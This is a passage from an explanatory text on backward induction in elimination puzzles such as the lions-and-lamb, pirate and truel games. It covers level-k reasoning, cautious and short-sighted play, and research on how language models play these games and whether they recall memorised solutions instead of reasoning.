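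Another reason is that errors do not stay small. A slip in adding up a bill usually leaves a total that is nearly right. Among the lions, each step reverses the one before, so one faulty step turns the answer into its opposite and a second turns it back. Suppose someone knows that the last of ten lions eats, and gets each of the nine remaining steps right with probability 0.9. The final answer is right if the number of slips is even, which has probability

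(1 + 0.8⁹)/2 ≈ 0.57.

That is little better than tossing a coin. The chance of making no slips is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so nearly a third of the right answers would come from slips that cancelled out. A solver who spots the pattern after three or four lions avoids most of this risk. For everyone else, the full plan is much better evidence of how they reasoned than their answer about the lamb.

### Level-k reasoning

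The most common way to describe incomplete reasoning about others is by levels. A level-0 player does not reason about the other players. A player at any higher level assumes that the others reason exactly one step less and plays the best response to them. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, Schipper and Zhou (2023) find the idea in a 1928 book by Oskar Morgenstern. In the book, Sherlock Holmes, travelling to Dover, gets off at an earlier station because he expects Moriarty to overtake him on a faster train. If Moriarty foresaw this, he would go to that station, and Holmes should then stay on to Dover.

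To apply this to the lions, suppose that a level-0 lion always eats, as a hungry lion might. The table gives the plans for four lions from front to back. S means staying idle (declining to eat), and C means charging (eating).

| Level | Expects the others to follow | Own plan | Correct positions, counting from the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | CCCC | last one |
| 1 | CCCC | SSSC | last two |
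| 2 | SSSC | CCSC | last three |
| 3 | CCSC | SCSC | all four |

A level-1 lion expects the next lion to eat, so it stays unless it is last. A level-2 lion expects the others to stay unless they are last, so it eats if it is in the first two positions. Lions at level 3 and above follow the backward-induction solution.

In a line of any length, a level-k lion is right in the last k + 1 positions and makes the same move in every position further forward. A lion should eat exactly when the next one will stay, so if level k − 1 is right in the last k positions, level k is right in the last k + 1. Level k − 1 repeats one move in all the positions in front of the last k, so level k repeats the opposite move in all the positions in front of the last k + 1. At the front of a long line, odd levels stay and even levels eat.

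With ten lions, only reasoning at level 9 or above gives the whole solution. But the first lion stays at every odd level, so a level-1 solver correctly says that the lamb lives, even though they get four of the ten positions wrong.

### How much depends on level 0

The plan assigned to each level depends on how level 0 behaves. Experimenters often assume that level 0 chooses at random. With payoffs of 8, 4 and 0, eating in front of a lion that tosses a coin is worth 4 on average, the same as staying. A level-1 lion is then indifferent in every position except the last, so all eight four-lion plans that end in C count as level 1, including the full solution. Level 1 would stay unless last if the payoff for staying were 5, and would eat everywhere if it were 3. If level 0 always stays, level 1 eats everywhere and "stay unless last" becomes the level-2 plan.

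Schipper and Zhou prove that any choice compatible with common belief in rationality can be a level-1 choice under some assumption about level 0. They conclude that experimenters must fix that assumption before they look at the data, or the levels will mean little.

Level-0 players need not exist, since the theory only requires level-1 players to believe in them. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) distinguishes how level-0 players behave from how others think they behave, and lets a level-2 player expect a mixture of levels 0 and 1. This mixture can change a level-2 lion's plan. If it thinks that more than half of the others always eat, it should stay unless it is last, as a level-1 lion would.

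Schipper and Zhou's own version lets players revise their view of the others during the game. A player assumes the others are at the highest level below their own that fits the moves so far, and returns to the original belief about level 0 if none fits. Suppose again that level 0 always eats, and that a level-2 lion in position 2 has just seen lion 1 eat. A level-1 lion would not have done that, so the level-2 lion now expects lion 3 to eat, as level 0 would, and stays. The level-2 plan becomes CSSC, and CCSC is now the level-3 plan. The plans change because the theory assigns all opponents the same level, so lion 1's move counts as evidence about lion 3. If lions draw conclusions about each opponent separately, as the independence assumption requires, the original table still holds.

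Depth of reasoning can be measured without level 0. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used games that reveal, under weaker assumptions, how many steps people take. She found that 93 per cent of her participants were rational and that 71 per cent were rational and also believed that others were. A similar measure for the lions is the number of correct positions in a row, counting from the back, since each lion further forward normally needs one more level of belief in the others' rationality. The plan SSSC therefore scores two. This would be a good measure if people could get the second-to-last position right only by thinking about the last lion.

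### Why people stay unless they are last

Players can also choose correctly out of caution. Staying guarantees 4, while eating with another lion next in line could yield 0. Only the last lion can eat without risk. Someone who always picks the move with the better worst case will therefore stay unless last, however long the line, without considering what any other lion would do. Dufwenberg and Van Essen call this plan conservative because it guarantees that a player is never dethroned. It was also the most common error in their experiment, and players could have made it through either level-1 reasoning or simple caution.

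Limited foresight has the same effect. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2015) studies players who can see only part of the game ahead. Suppose a lion can see only the next lion, assumes that lion is the last in line, and reasons perfectly from there. It stays unless it is last itself. In general, a lion that can see the next k lions follows the level-k plan. A short-sighted lion underestimates the length of the line, not the other lions' reasoning.

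An experimenter could distinguish level-1 reasoning from caution by replacing the next player with a machine and announcing that it stays idle nine times out of ten. Charging is then worth 7.2 on average. A level-1 player stayed only because they expected to be dethroned, so they should now charge. Someone who looks only at the worst case should still stay. Many cautious people are less extreme, and varying the machine's odds would show how much risk each will take. Short-sighted players should also charge, so this test would not separate them from level-1 players, but records of which payoffs each player looked at could help do so.

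Researchers can also ask people what they expect. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked people about their own plans in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, and what they believed other people's plans were. Using both, they classified a substantial fraction as level 1 or level 2. If a student at the front of a line stays idle but says that the next player will probably stay idle too, the student is not following the level-1 argument.

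People's reasons can also differ from what their choices suggest. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 50 students played short games, including a version of Reny's game, against a computer. Overall, their choices leaned slightly towards forward induction. But when the students explained their plans, they mostly cited their own attitude to risk and the attitude they attributed to the computer.

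*Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether people play safe because they doubt others. The experiment used four-player games similar to Kneeland's "ring games", which are unlike the ring of lions. Everyone chooses at the same time, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. The fourth player has one option that is best whatever the others do, so the games can be solved from the fourth player back to the first, much like a line of four lions. For the first three players, the safe option (the one with the best worst case) differs from the solution.

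The 293 participants played every position, both against computers they knew to be rational and against the recorded choices of other people. In the last position, over 97 per cent chose correctly. In the first, 38 per cent chose the safe option in both games against the computers, compared with 44 per cent against people. In the second position, the figures were 35 and 33 per cent. Removing doubt about the opponents' rationality therefore made little difference to how many people played safe.

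Some participants were right in the last two positions but wrong in the second. Among the lions, these plans are SSSC and CSSC, and SSSC is the safe one. In this group, 42.5 per cent played safe in both earlier positions against the computers, but only 24.4 per cent did so against people. This suggests that many people play safe when they can't follow the reasoning any further, whatever they think of their opponents. However, the instructions described the computers' rationality layer by layer, which may have taught some participants the method and confused others.

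*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* separates reasoning ability from beliefs about others by comparing games in which everyone chooses at once with versions played in turn, where the same level of play takes one more step of reasoning. More than half of the people classed as level 2 or level 3 could not take the extra step. The others could reason further than their original choices showed, so a person's observed level depends on both ability and beliefs.

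### Other errors and the answers they give

Each of the mistakes in this table leads to a definite answer.

| Reasoning | Plan for 3 lions | Plan for 4 lions | Lamb with 3 lions | Lamb with 4 lions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | CSC | SCSC | eaten | lives |
| Staying unless last | SSC | SSSC | lives | lives |
| Level 2, or seeing only two lions ahead | CSC | CCSC | eaten | eaten |
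| Assuming that hungry lions always eat | CCC | CCCC | eaten | eaten |
| Counting one lion too many | SCS | CSCS | lives | eaten |
| Numbering the lions from the wrong end | CSC | CSCS | eaten | eaten |
| Passing a refused lamb to the next lion | CSC | SCSC | eaten | eaten |

Counting one lion too many reverses the answer for every N. It also makes the last lion refuse a safe meal, which should alert the solver to the mistake. Many people probably find the right pattern and miscount only at the end, applying the answer for four lions to three.

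Numbering the lions from the wrong end is a harder mistake to notice. Counting from the back, the odd-numbered lions eat. Someone who applies this rule from the front gets the right plan when N is odd, because each lion's two numbers are then both odd or both even, but the wrong plan when N is even. The Incidental Economist correctly concludes that the even-numbered cannibals would eat, but only because there are ten of them, numbered from the front. With nine, the odd-numbered cannibals would eat.

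The answer in the last row of the table uses a rule from the cannibals' game, where a refused sailor is offered to the next cannibal. The plan is right, but with that rule the lamb always dies. It is easy to make the same kind of error in the pirate game. The version from CEMC (2021), a mathematics education centre at the University of Waterloo, has the usual five pirates and 100 coins, but the proposer goes overboard if the vote is tied. Someone who reuses the division (98, 0, 1, 0, 1) from the better-known version will get this one wrong.

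Familiarity with a puzzle can therefore lead to wrong answers. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine language models, without extended reasoning, got 84.9 per cent of the originals right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered versions. For 100 adults the figures were 50.5 and 80.5 per cent. Most of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for the removed trick.

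Two studies of earlier models found similar errors in logic puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, gave eleven models 149 variations on 25 well-known puzzles, and the models sometimes confidently repeated the solution to the original puzzle. According to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), even models that reasoned at length repeated the original solution about a fifth of the time on puzzles altered to be easy. A person new to the lion puzzle is more likely to be misled by caution, while a solver who has seen many such puzzles is more likely to be misled by a remembered rule.

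### Mistakes and disagreements about the premises

Some people give a different answer because they reject a premise, which is not a mistake in reasoning. The Conversation describes a group of lions on an island, not a line, so a reader could fairly ask which lion goes first or whether two could pounce together. As the ring game shows, rational lions would produce the same odd-even pattern if they pounced together, but less error would be enough to disrupt it. Another reader may object that real lions can't reason this way, which is true but doesn't affect what would follow if they could.

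It is also reasonable to doubt that the other players are rational. As the earlier calculations showed, a lion that expects mistakes may be right to depart from the solution, and whether it should then eat or stay depends on how much it minds hunger.

To separate mistakes from disagreements, it helps to ask people what would happen if all the lions were rational and this were common knowledge, and also what they would do with the actual players. Someone can answer the first question correctly and still do nothing when playing with strangers, without making an error. A wrong answer to the first question may be a mistake, unless the person can name the premise they dispute. For three or more lions, a careful reader might agree with Stalnaker that common knowledge of rationality does not settle what would happen.

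### Asking questions that reveal the reasoning

A yes-or-no question about whether the lamb is eaten is a weak test, because a guess is right half the time and a bad method can also give the right answer. Popular versions have a hundred lions or tigers, an even number, so anyone who assumes that a predator eats only if it is the last one left will correctly answer that the lamb survives. Asking about several values of N helps, but four different errors in the table lead to the answer that the lamb is always eaten, which is right whenever N is odd.

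Asking for the whole plan is better, because a person who tosses a coin for each position has one chance in 16 of getting the plan for four lions right, and one in 4,096 of getting those for three, four and five lions all right. The question about the lamb is still worth asking, because only that answer reveals that a solver has carried over the cannibals' rule.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, state a general requirement for tests of this kind. If a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action that a level-k player takes, a game can distinguish depths of reasoning up to K only if

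a⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ a⁽ʲ⁾ whenever 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K.

An answer can reveal a player's depth of reasoning only if each depth produces a different action. This fails in a negotiation where two players divide a pool of items and the best reply to any demand is to claim everything left over. Level 0 demands some of the items, and level 1 claims the rest. Level 2 claims what level 1 left, which is what level 0 demanded, so an observer cannot tell level 2 from level 0.

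Zhang and Sarkar also prove that K can be at most one less than the number of different actions that the levels produce. The front lion has only two possible choices, so its choice cannot distinguish more than levels 0 and 1. In a long line, for example, level 2 eats, as level 0 does. Whole plans distinguish more levels, because if level 0 always eats, levels 0 to N − 1 each give a different plan. Four lions have 16 possible plans, but the levels produce only four of them, so the limit is 3, not 15.

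Meeting this requirement does not guarantee a good test. The plan SSSC differs from the plans at all the other levels, but a cautious player writes it too. A solver can also reach the right plan without reasoning that deeply, by noticing after two or three lions that the moves alternate and continuing the pattern. Zhang and Sarkar test language models with games, one of which they designed to catch this shortcut. Five players in a ring each name a number from 1 to 20 and receive that amount, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number, or plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. Starting from 20, successive levels of reasoning give 20, 17, 14, 11 and 18, whereas someone who just keeps subtracting 3 gives 8 as the last number.

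A small change to the lion puzzle can show whether a solver is working through each lion's choice. Suppose there are six lions in line, and all of them know that lion 4 never eats. Lion 3 can then eat safely, so lion 2 does not eat, and lion 1 eats the lamb. A solver who relies on the usual rule for even numbers will wrongly say that the lamb lives.

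## How language models play elimination games and games with a known last round

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can play the same games as people. An experimenter describes the rules in a written prompt, and the model replies with a move, often with reasons. Experimenters can repeat this thousands of times at little expense, but few have used elimination games, and nobody appears to have published a test of current models on the lions, pirate or truel puzzles. The evidence comes from 2024 work on pirates and shoot-outs, and from 2026 studies of games with a known last round.

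### Ten copies of a model share out the gold

In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games. Two of these, a pirate game and a shoot-out, are elimination games in which ten copies of the same model play one another. The table gives average scores out of 100 over five games for some of the models.

| Model | Pirate game | Shoot-out |
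|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0125 version) | 71.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57.4 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65.6 | 92.7 |

All these models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The scores were hard to interpret even at the time because of how the study calculated them.

The pirate game follows Stewart's rules, but the numbering starts with the fiercest pirate, so pirate 1 proposes first. By backward induction, he keeps 96 of the 100 coins and gives one each to pirates 3, 5, 7 and 9. The next table shows one game between copies of GPT-3.5.

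| Proposer | Proposal | Votes in favour | Distance from the solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | keeps 100 | 1 of 10 | 8 | overboard |
| Pirate 2 | keeps 99, gives 1 to pirate 4 | 4 of 9 | 6 | overboard |
| Pirate 3 | keeps 50, gives 44 to pirate 10 and 1 to each of the others | 8 of 8 | 94 | accepted |

The distance is the sum, over all the pirates, of the absolute difference between the coins each gets in the proposal and in the backward solution. Pirate 1 kept four coins too many and left out four bribes of one coin each, so his distance is 8. A smaller distance earns a better mark, so Pirate 1 did very well by this measure, although everyone else voted against him and he went overboard, the worst result a pirate can have. Pirate 3, the only proposer to survive, got by far the worst mark.

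The distance does not show whether a proposal would pass, and a few missing coins can decide the vote. If pirate 1 had kept 92 coins and given two each to pirates 3, 5, 7 and 9, his distance would also have been 8. Rational pirates would have passed that proposal rather than drown him, because those four would get nothing from pirate 2.

Huang and colleagues give the game in the table 80.6 points, the average of a proposal score and a voting score. The three proposals have a mean distance of 36 out of a possible 200, which gives 82 points, and 19 of the 24 votes were correct by the study's rule, which gives 79. The same calculation gives strange results for other crews. If every proposer demands all 100 coins and everybody else always votes no, eight pirates go overboard before pirate 9 can pass a proposal with his own vote, and the crew scores about 99. If pirate 1 instead offers everyone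 ten coins and they all accept, nobody dies and the crew scores 57. Pirate 1 has given away far more than he needed to, but he is much better off than the pirates who drowned in the other crew.

A better measure would be the number of coins the proposer would get if rational pirates voted on his proposal, compared with the 96 he could have had. Pirate 1's demand for all the coins would score zero, because rational pirates would vote it down.

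The rule for marking votes can also be wrong for one voter per round, the pirate who would propose next. Under this rule, a pirate should accept two or more coins, reject an offer of none, and accept a single coin only if his number and the proposer's are both odd or both even. This is right for the other voters, who can expect at most one coin from the next proposer, but the next proposer can expect about 96. If pirate 1 offers pirate 2 two coins, pirate 2 should refuse and take over, but the study would mark his vote as wrong. This made no difference in the game above, because the next pirate in line never got an offer of more than one coin.

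Even with better marking, it would be hard to say how well GPT-3.5 reasoned. Two pirates voted for pirate 2's proposal although it gave them nothing. Pirate 4 then accepted one coin from pirate 3, when rejecting it might have let him keep 97. But he had watched two proposers drown, so he might reasonably have doubted that his own proposal would pass. Pirate 3's generosity could also have been a reaction to the two deaths. Huang and colleagues found that, across the eight games, GPT-3.5 mostly responded to the previous round's result and did not work out the best plan.

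Rewording the instructions also changed GPT-3.5's score considerably in three games, including the pirate game. Asking the model to think step by step raised its average over all eight games from 45.9 to 57.9, but the improvements the study singles out were in games other than the pirate game.

### Shooting when it is better to miss

In the shoot-out, ten players with hit rates from 35 to 80 per cent take turns firing, from least to most accurate, until one is left. As in the truels described earlier, they have unlimited bullets and may miss on purpose. Huang and colleagues simplify the scoring by counting only how often a player aims at the most accurate opponent.

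Huang and colleagues criticise GPT-3.5 for never missing on purpose. Late in one game, players 7, 8 and 10 were left, with hit rates of 65, 70 and 80 per cent. Player 7 shot at player 10, and player 8 then shot at player 7. Huang and colleagues say that player 7 should have missed deliberately and let player 8 shoot at player 10.

The arithmetic supports them. In a duel with player 8, player 7 wins with probability

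0.65 / (1 − 0.35 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

if it fires first, but only 0.3 × 0.73 ≈ 0.22 if player 8 does. Hitting player 10 gives player 8 the first shot. If players 8 and 10 would otherwise aim at each other, player 7's overall chance of winning is about 72 per cent if it fires into the air and 39 per cent if it aims at player 10. Copies of GPT-3.5 rarely aimed at the best shot, so it might be more realistic to suppose that the other two pick their targets at random. Missing is still better, by 36 per cent to 27.

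Yet the study's scoring counts player 7's shot at player 10 as correct, because player 10 was the most accurate shooter. Player 7 would have scored lower by missing on purpose, as the study recommends. A high score in the shoot-out is therefore not evidence of good play with three players left. It may not be evidence of good play with ten players either, since Huang and colleagues note that the equilibria become much more complicated as the number of players grows.

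The score does show whether a model picks targets by their skill. A player who aimed at random would score about 31 if the game had equally many shots for each number of surviving players. GPT-3.5's average of 28.6 is close to this, while Llama 3.1 405B's 92.7 means it almost always aimed at the most accurate opponent.

*From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), which compared chatbots on various tasks, includes a puzzle with three gunners. Llama 2 70B, answering as the weakest gunner, chose to shoot at gunner C, who never misses. Its stated reasons were that this would remove the most dangerous opponent and that gunner B would then have to shoot at C. These reasons contradict each other, because if C is dead, B can only shoot at the weakest gunner. GPT-4 did best of the models in this comparison.

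### The models have to know when the game ends

Games with a known last round test some of the same reasoning. The usual example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players who use backward induction defect in every round. The 2026 studies use more recent models.

Backward induction requires the players to know which round is last. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared the models' play with backward induction, but the prompts gave only the current round number, not the total of 15. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent to the end. The corrected version withdraws the comparison because cooperating can be sensible for players who expect the game to continue.

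### Ten chances to attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, varied only what the models were told about the game's length. Two copies of a model choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game stops as soon as either attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking alone, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game had at most ten periods. In one condition the prompt said that the number of periods was unknown, and in another that there were exactly ten. Each model played 20 games in each condition. The counts below are calculated from Chupilkin's percentages.

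| Model | Games with an attack, end unknown | Games with an attack, ten periods announced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 ended in the first period. The models also wrote down reasons for each choice. Gemini said it would use backward induction, reasoned from period 10 back to period 1 and concluded that it should attack at once. GPT-5 wrote that "by backward induction ATTACK weakly dominates in every period". Both models produced the argument without a prompt that named it.

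It is less clear how much the argument affected what they did. GPT-5 and Gemini nearly always attacked even when there was no known last period to reason back from. In those games GPT-5 gave a different reason, that attacking rules out the worst result. The same caution keeps a lion from eating unless it is last, although here the cautious move is to attack. Since GPT-5 would have attacked anyway, its attacks in games with a known end are weak evidence of backward induction. Sonnet never attacked without a known end but attacked in every game with one, which is much better evidence that knowing the end mattered.

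Chupilkin sorted the written reasons by recurring phrases and classed 27.3 per cent of those in the ten-period games as backward induction, compared with 1.2 per cent when the end was unknown. The share of agents who used the argument may be higher than 27.3 per cent, because each agent wrote a reason in every period and the 60 games that ended immediately therefore supplied only about 28 per cent of all the reasons. Chupilkin points out that the reasons are generated text and not a direct record of how the model reached its choice.

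The prompt also does not fully determine the backward solution, because it ranks the four results but does not specify whether payoffs add up across periods. If only the final result counts, both agents should attack from the start, as Gemini concluded. Suppose instead that payoffs add up and the results are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each period. Both agents attack in period 10 and get 2. In period 9, an agent facing a peaceful opponent gets 4 by attacking, but 3 + 2 = 5 by waiting and attacking in period 10. Peace until the last period is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, although immediate attack is one too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, attacking brings 5 and waiting only 3 + 1 = 4, so both should attack at once even if payoffs add up.

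Sonnet seems to have assumed that payoffs add up across periods. In the games with no known end, it wrote that attacking would sacrifice "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for a single good one. Twenty of the ten-period games got past the first period, and one lasted until the tenth. The agents in these games may have failed to complete the backward induction, or they may have understood the payoffs as Sonnet did. Stating the payoffs in numbers and specifying whether they add up would have settled what good play was.

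In 28 of the 80 ten-period games, one agent attacked while the other held back. Both were copies of the same model with the same instructions, so the model did not consistently follow a single plan. Chupilkin found that letting the agents exchange messages reduced attacks from 65 to 42.5 per cent of games, but tested this only in games with an unknown end. Allowing messages in games with a known end would be a harder test of the argument, since promises should make no difference to agents who are sure that both will attack in the last period.

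### Cooperating in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The ten cooperation games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the prompts stated the total number of rounds. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model cooperated in selected rounds, pooled over the cooperation games.

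| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round, according to the studies that Affonso cites.

GPT-5 Nano plays closest to the backward-induction solution, but this does not show that it reasoned backwards. Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round of a prisoner's dilemma, so a player who ignored the other rounds would also defect. Affonso describes GPT-5 Nano as treating each round separately.

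Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about as often in round 9 as in round 8 and never in round 10, so it clearly took account of the end. One more step of backward induction would justify defecting in round 9 too, but only against an opponent sure to defect in round 10. The larger models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro, faced only simple programs with fixed rules. One of them, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player earns 14 points in ten rounds against tit-for-tat by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is therefore the best against this opponent, and GPT-5 Nano's is poor. As in the centipede game, a player who understands backward induction may have good reason not to follow it.

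Doubt about the opponent cannot explain Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting in that round earns more whatever the opponent does. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they still cited fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasons in round 10. Affonso also says they might not be inclined to apply backward induction. The last round requires only a comparison of payoffs, so different preferences seem more likely. The sample prompt in the paper lists the points for each result and asks for a choice, but it does not tell the model to earn as many points as it can.

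Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 100 per cent to about 57, probably in response to the programs that defected. The drop does not look like a reaction to the approaching end either, since most of it came in round 2, when cooperation fell to 70.8 per cent. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection, so it may have cooperated in nearly every last round against programs that did not defect.

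These results do not contradict Chupilkin's finding that Sonnet attacked in every ten-period game. Chupilkin's games ended as soon as either agent attacked, and the whole game was then counted as an attack. If each of two agents held back 90 per cent of the time in every period, the chance of ten peaceful periods would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Affonso counted individual choices, and one defection did not end the game. The prompts were also very different. Affonso labelled the choices with neutral letters, while Chupilkin called one of them "attack" and listed attacking alone as the best result.

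The larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the figures for Opus 4.6 come from 72 games and those for Gemini 3 Pro from 61. A finding about one model may also not hold for its successor, because cooperation differed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

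Affonso also had the models play centipede games with six and ten turns, but reports the results only as part of a combined score for strategic depth, which also covers number-guessing games. Models that reason at length before answering had higher combined scores than their ordinary versions in all three pairs compared.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a different test of the centipede, which would give more information about each model's plan. It records the probability that a model assigns to taking and to passing at each of six turns. The chance that the game ends on turn 3, for example, is the chance of passing on turns 1 and 2 multiplied by the chance of taking on turn 3. Like the written plans in the lions' experiment, this method covers turns that play would rarely reach. It could show, for example, that a model was certain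 to take on turn 6 but usually passed on turn 5, which would mean that it made the right last move but did not extend the backward induction to the turn before.

### Whether defection comes earlier with experience

People who play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known end tend to cooperate at first and defect near the end. They also tend to start defecting earlier as they gain experience. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo families, reason at length before answering. The other two are ordinary chat models from the Llama and Gemma families.

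Five copies of a model formed a group, and every pair played a match. The prompt gave the length of the match, exactly ten rounds, and the goal, the highest total score. The group then played again, with each agent receiving an anonymous record of its earlier matches. If the agents were learning to reason backwards, their first defection should have moved from round 10 to round 9, and so on.

The models did not show this pattern clearly. Some agents defected early, apparently at random, and others switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. The round of the first defection is a less useful measure for these agents, because one that defects in round 2 and then cooperates until the end has not followed the backward argument.

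The written reasoning suggests what some of the models were doing instead. In a longer match against a fixed program, Qwen let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth

5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1,

which is always more, so Qwen chose to defect. The calculation is correct for one round. But it leaves out how the opponent might respond later, and it does not mention the last round. It would give the same answer in a game with no end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found no small model that reasoned back from the last round.

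Jung and colleagues then added a reminder to the prompt that the best move for a single round may not lead to the highest total. With the reminder, Qwen cooperated more and defected later, while Llama changed little. A model that had worked back from round 10 would already have considered the whole match, so the reminder should have added no new information. Qwen's response therefore supports the view that it had been choosing its moves one round at a time, though the reminder may also have worked as a hint to cooperate.

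The groups in that comparison also included two agents told to keep cooperating and not to defect just because the end was near. The other agents had good reason to cooperate with them for most of the match. Without the reminder, adding these two agents delayed the remaining Qwen agents' first defection by about 1.3 rounds on average, but the remaining Gemma agents' first defection came about 2.9 rounds earlier. Later defection could therefore be a sensible response to cooperative partners rather than a sign that a model is worse at backward induction.

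One added sentence changed Qwen's play in a game whose rules and payoffs stayed the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out a way to check for such effects. It repeats a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times in each condition, varying how the prompt describes the player's character, explains the game and presents the earlier rounds. Chupilkin's results held up when any one of the four models was left out, but that check used the same prompts throughout, so it cannot show whether Sonnet would still have attacked in every ten-period game if the two options had been labelled with neutral letters.

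## Whether a language model works the answer out or recalls it

The lions, the pirates and the three-way duel appear many times on the web, usually with their solutions. Language models learn from web text, so a model that correctly answers that ten lions spare the lamb may be repeating something from its training. It might have memorized the answer for a particular number of lions, the rule about odd and even numbers, or the method of starting from the last lion. Memorizing the method is not a weakness, since most people who can solve the puzzle also learned the method from somebody else. But a model that has memorized only the answer fails when the number of lions changes, and one that has memorized only the rule fails when another important detail changes, such as one lion's appetite. Researchers therefore change the problem to find out which of these a model has memorized.

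### Familiar puzzles with small changes

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* took 97 well-known puzzles and altered a few words in each to make the answer obvious. One original puzzle asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour if, whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can't, but proving it takes some work with remainders. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and turn maroon. The study's examples are about chameleons, socks and river crossings, not players who anticipate one another, so they are evidence about recall in general and not about backward induction.

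All ten models did worse on the easy versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

Some of the correct answers also came from recall. OpenAI's o1 answered that the chameleons could all turn maroon, but it never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow ones. It repeated the remainder argument from the original puzzle, found that the argument no longer ruled out maroon, and concluded that maroon must be possible. That doesn't follow, because something else might have prevented it.

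For 64 of the altered puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic but a new story, such as one about football fans who change teams when they meet. All nine models in this comparison did better with the new story. GPT-4o's score rose from 33 to 52 per cent and o3's from 75 to 80. The models could therefore solve some of these problems but got them wrong when the wording resembled a famous puzzle.

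The way the researchers chose the puzzles probably exaggerates both effects. The people altering them had instructions to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try again if they didn't. The new stories were selected in the opposite direction, since a model wrote each one and the procedure rejected any that the same model could not then answer. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the score of o3, one of the newest, fell the least.

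### Games with new payoffs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) made similar changes to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and rock–paper–scissors. Renaming the moves made little difference to the stronger models, although Mistral Large became less consistent. Changing the payoffs caused the models more difficulty.

In the altered prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4. Defecting is no longer always the better choice. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 1 + 5q on average and defecting is worth 2 + 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above one third.

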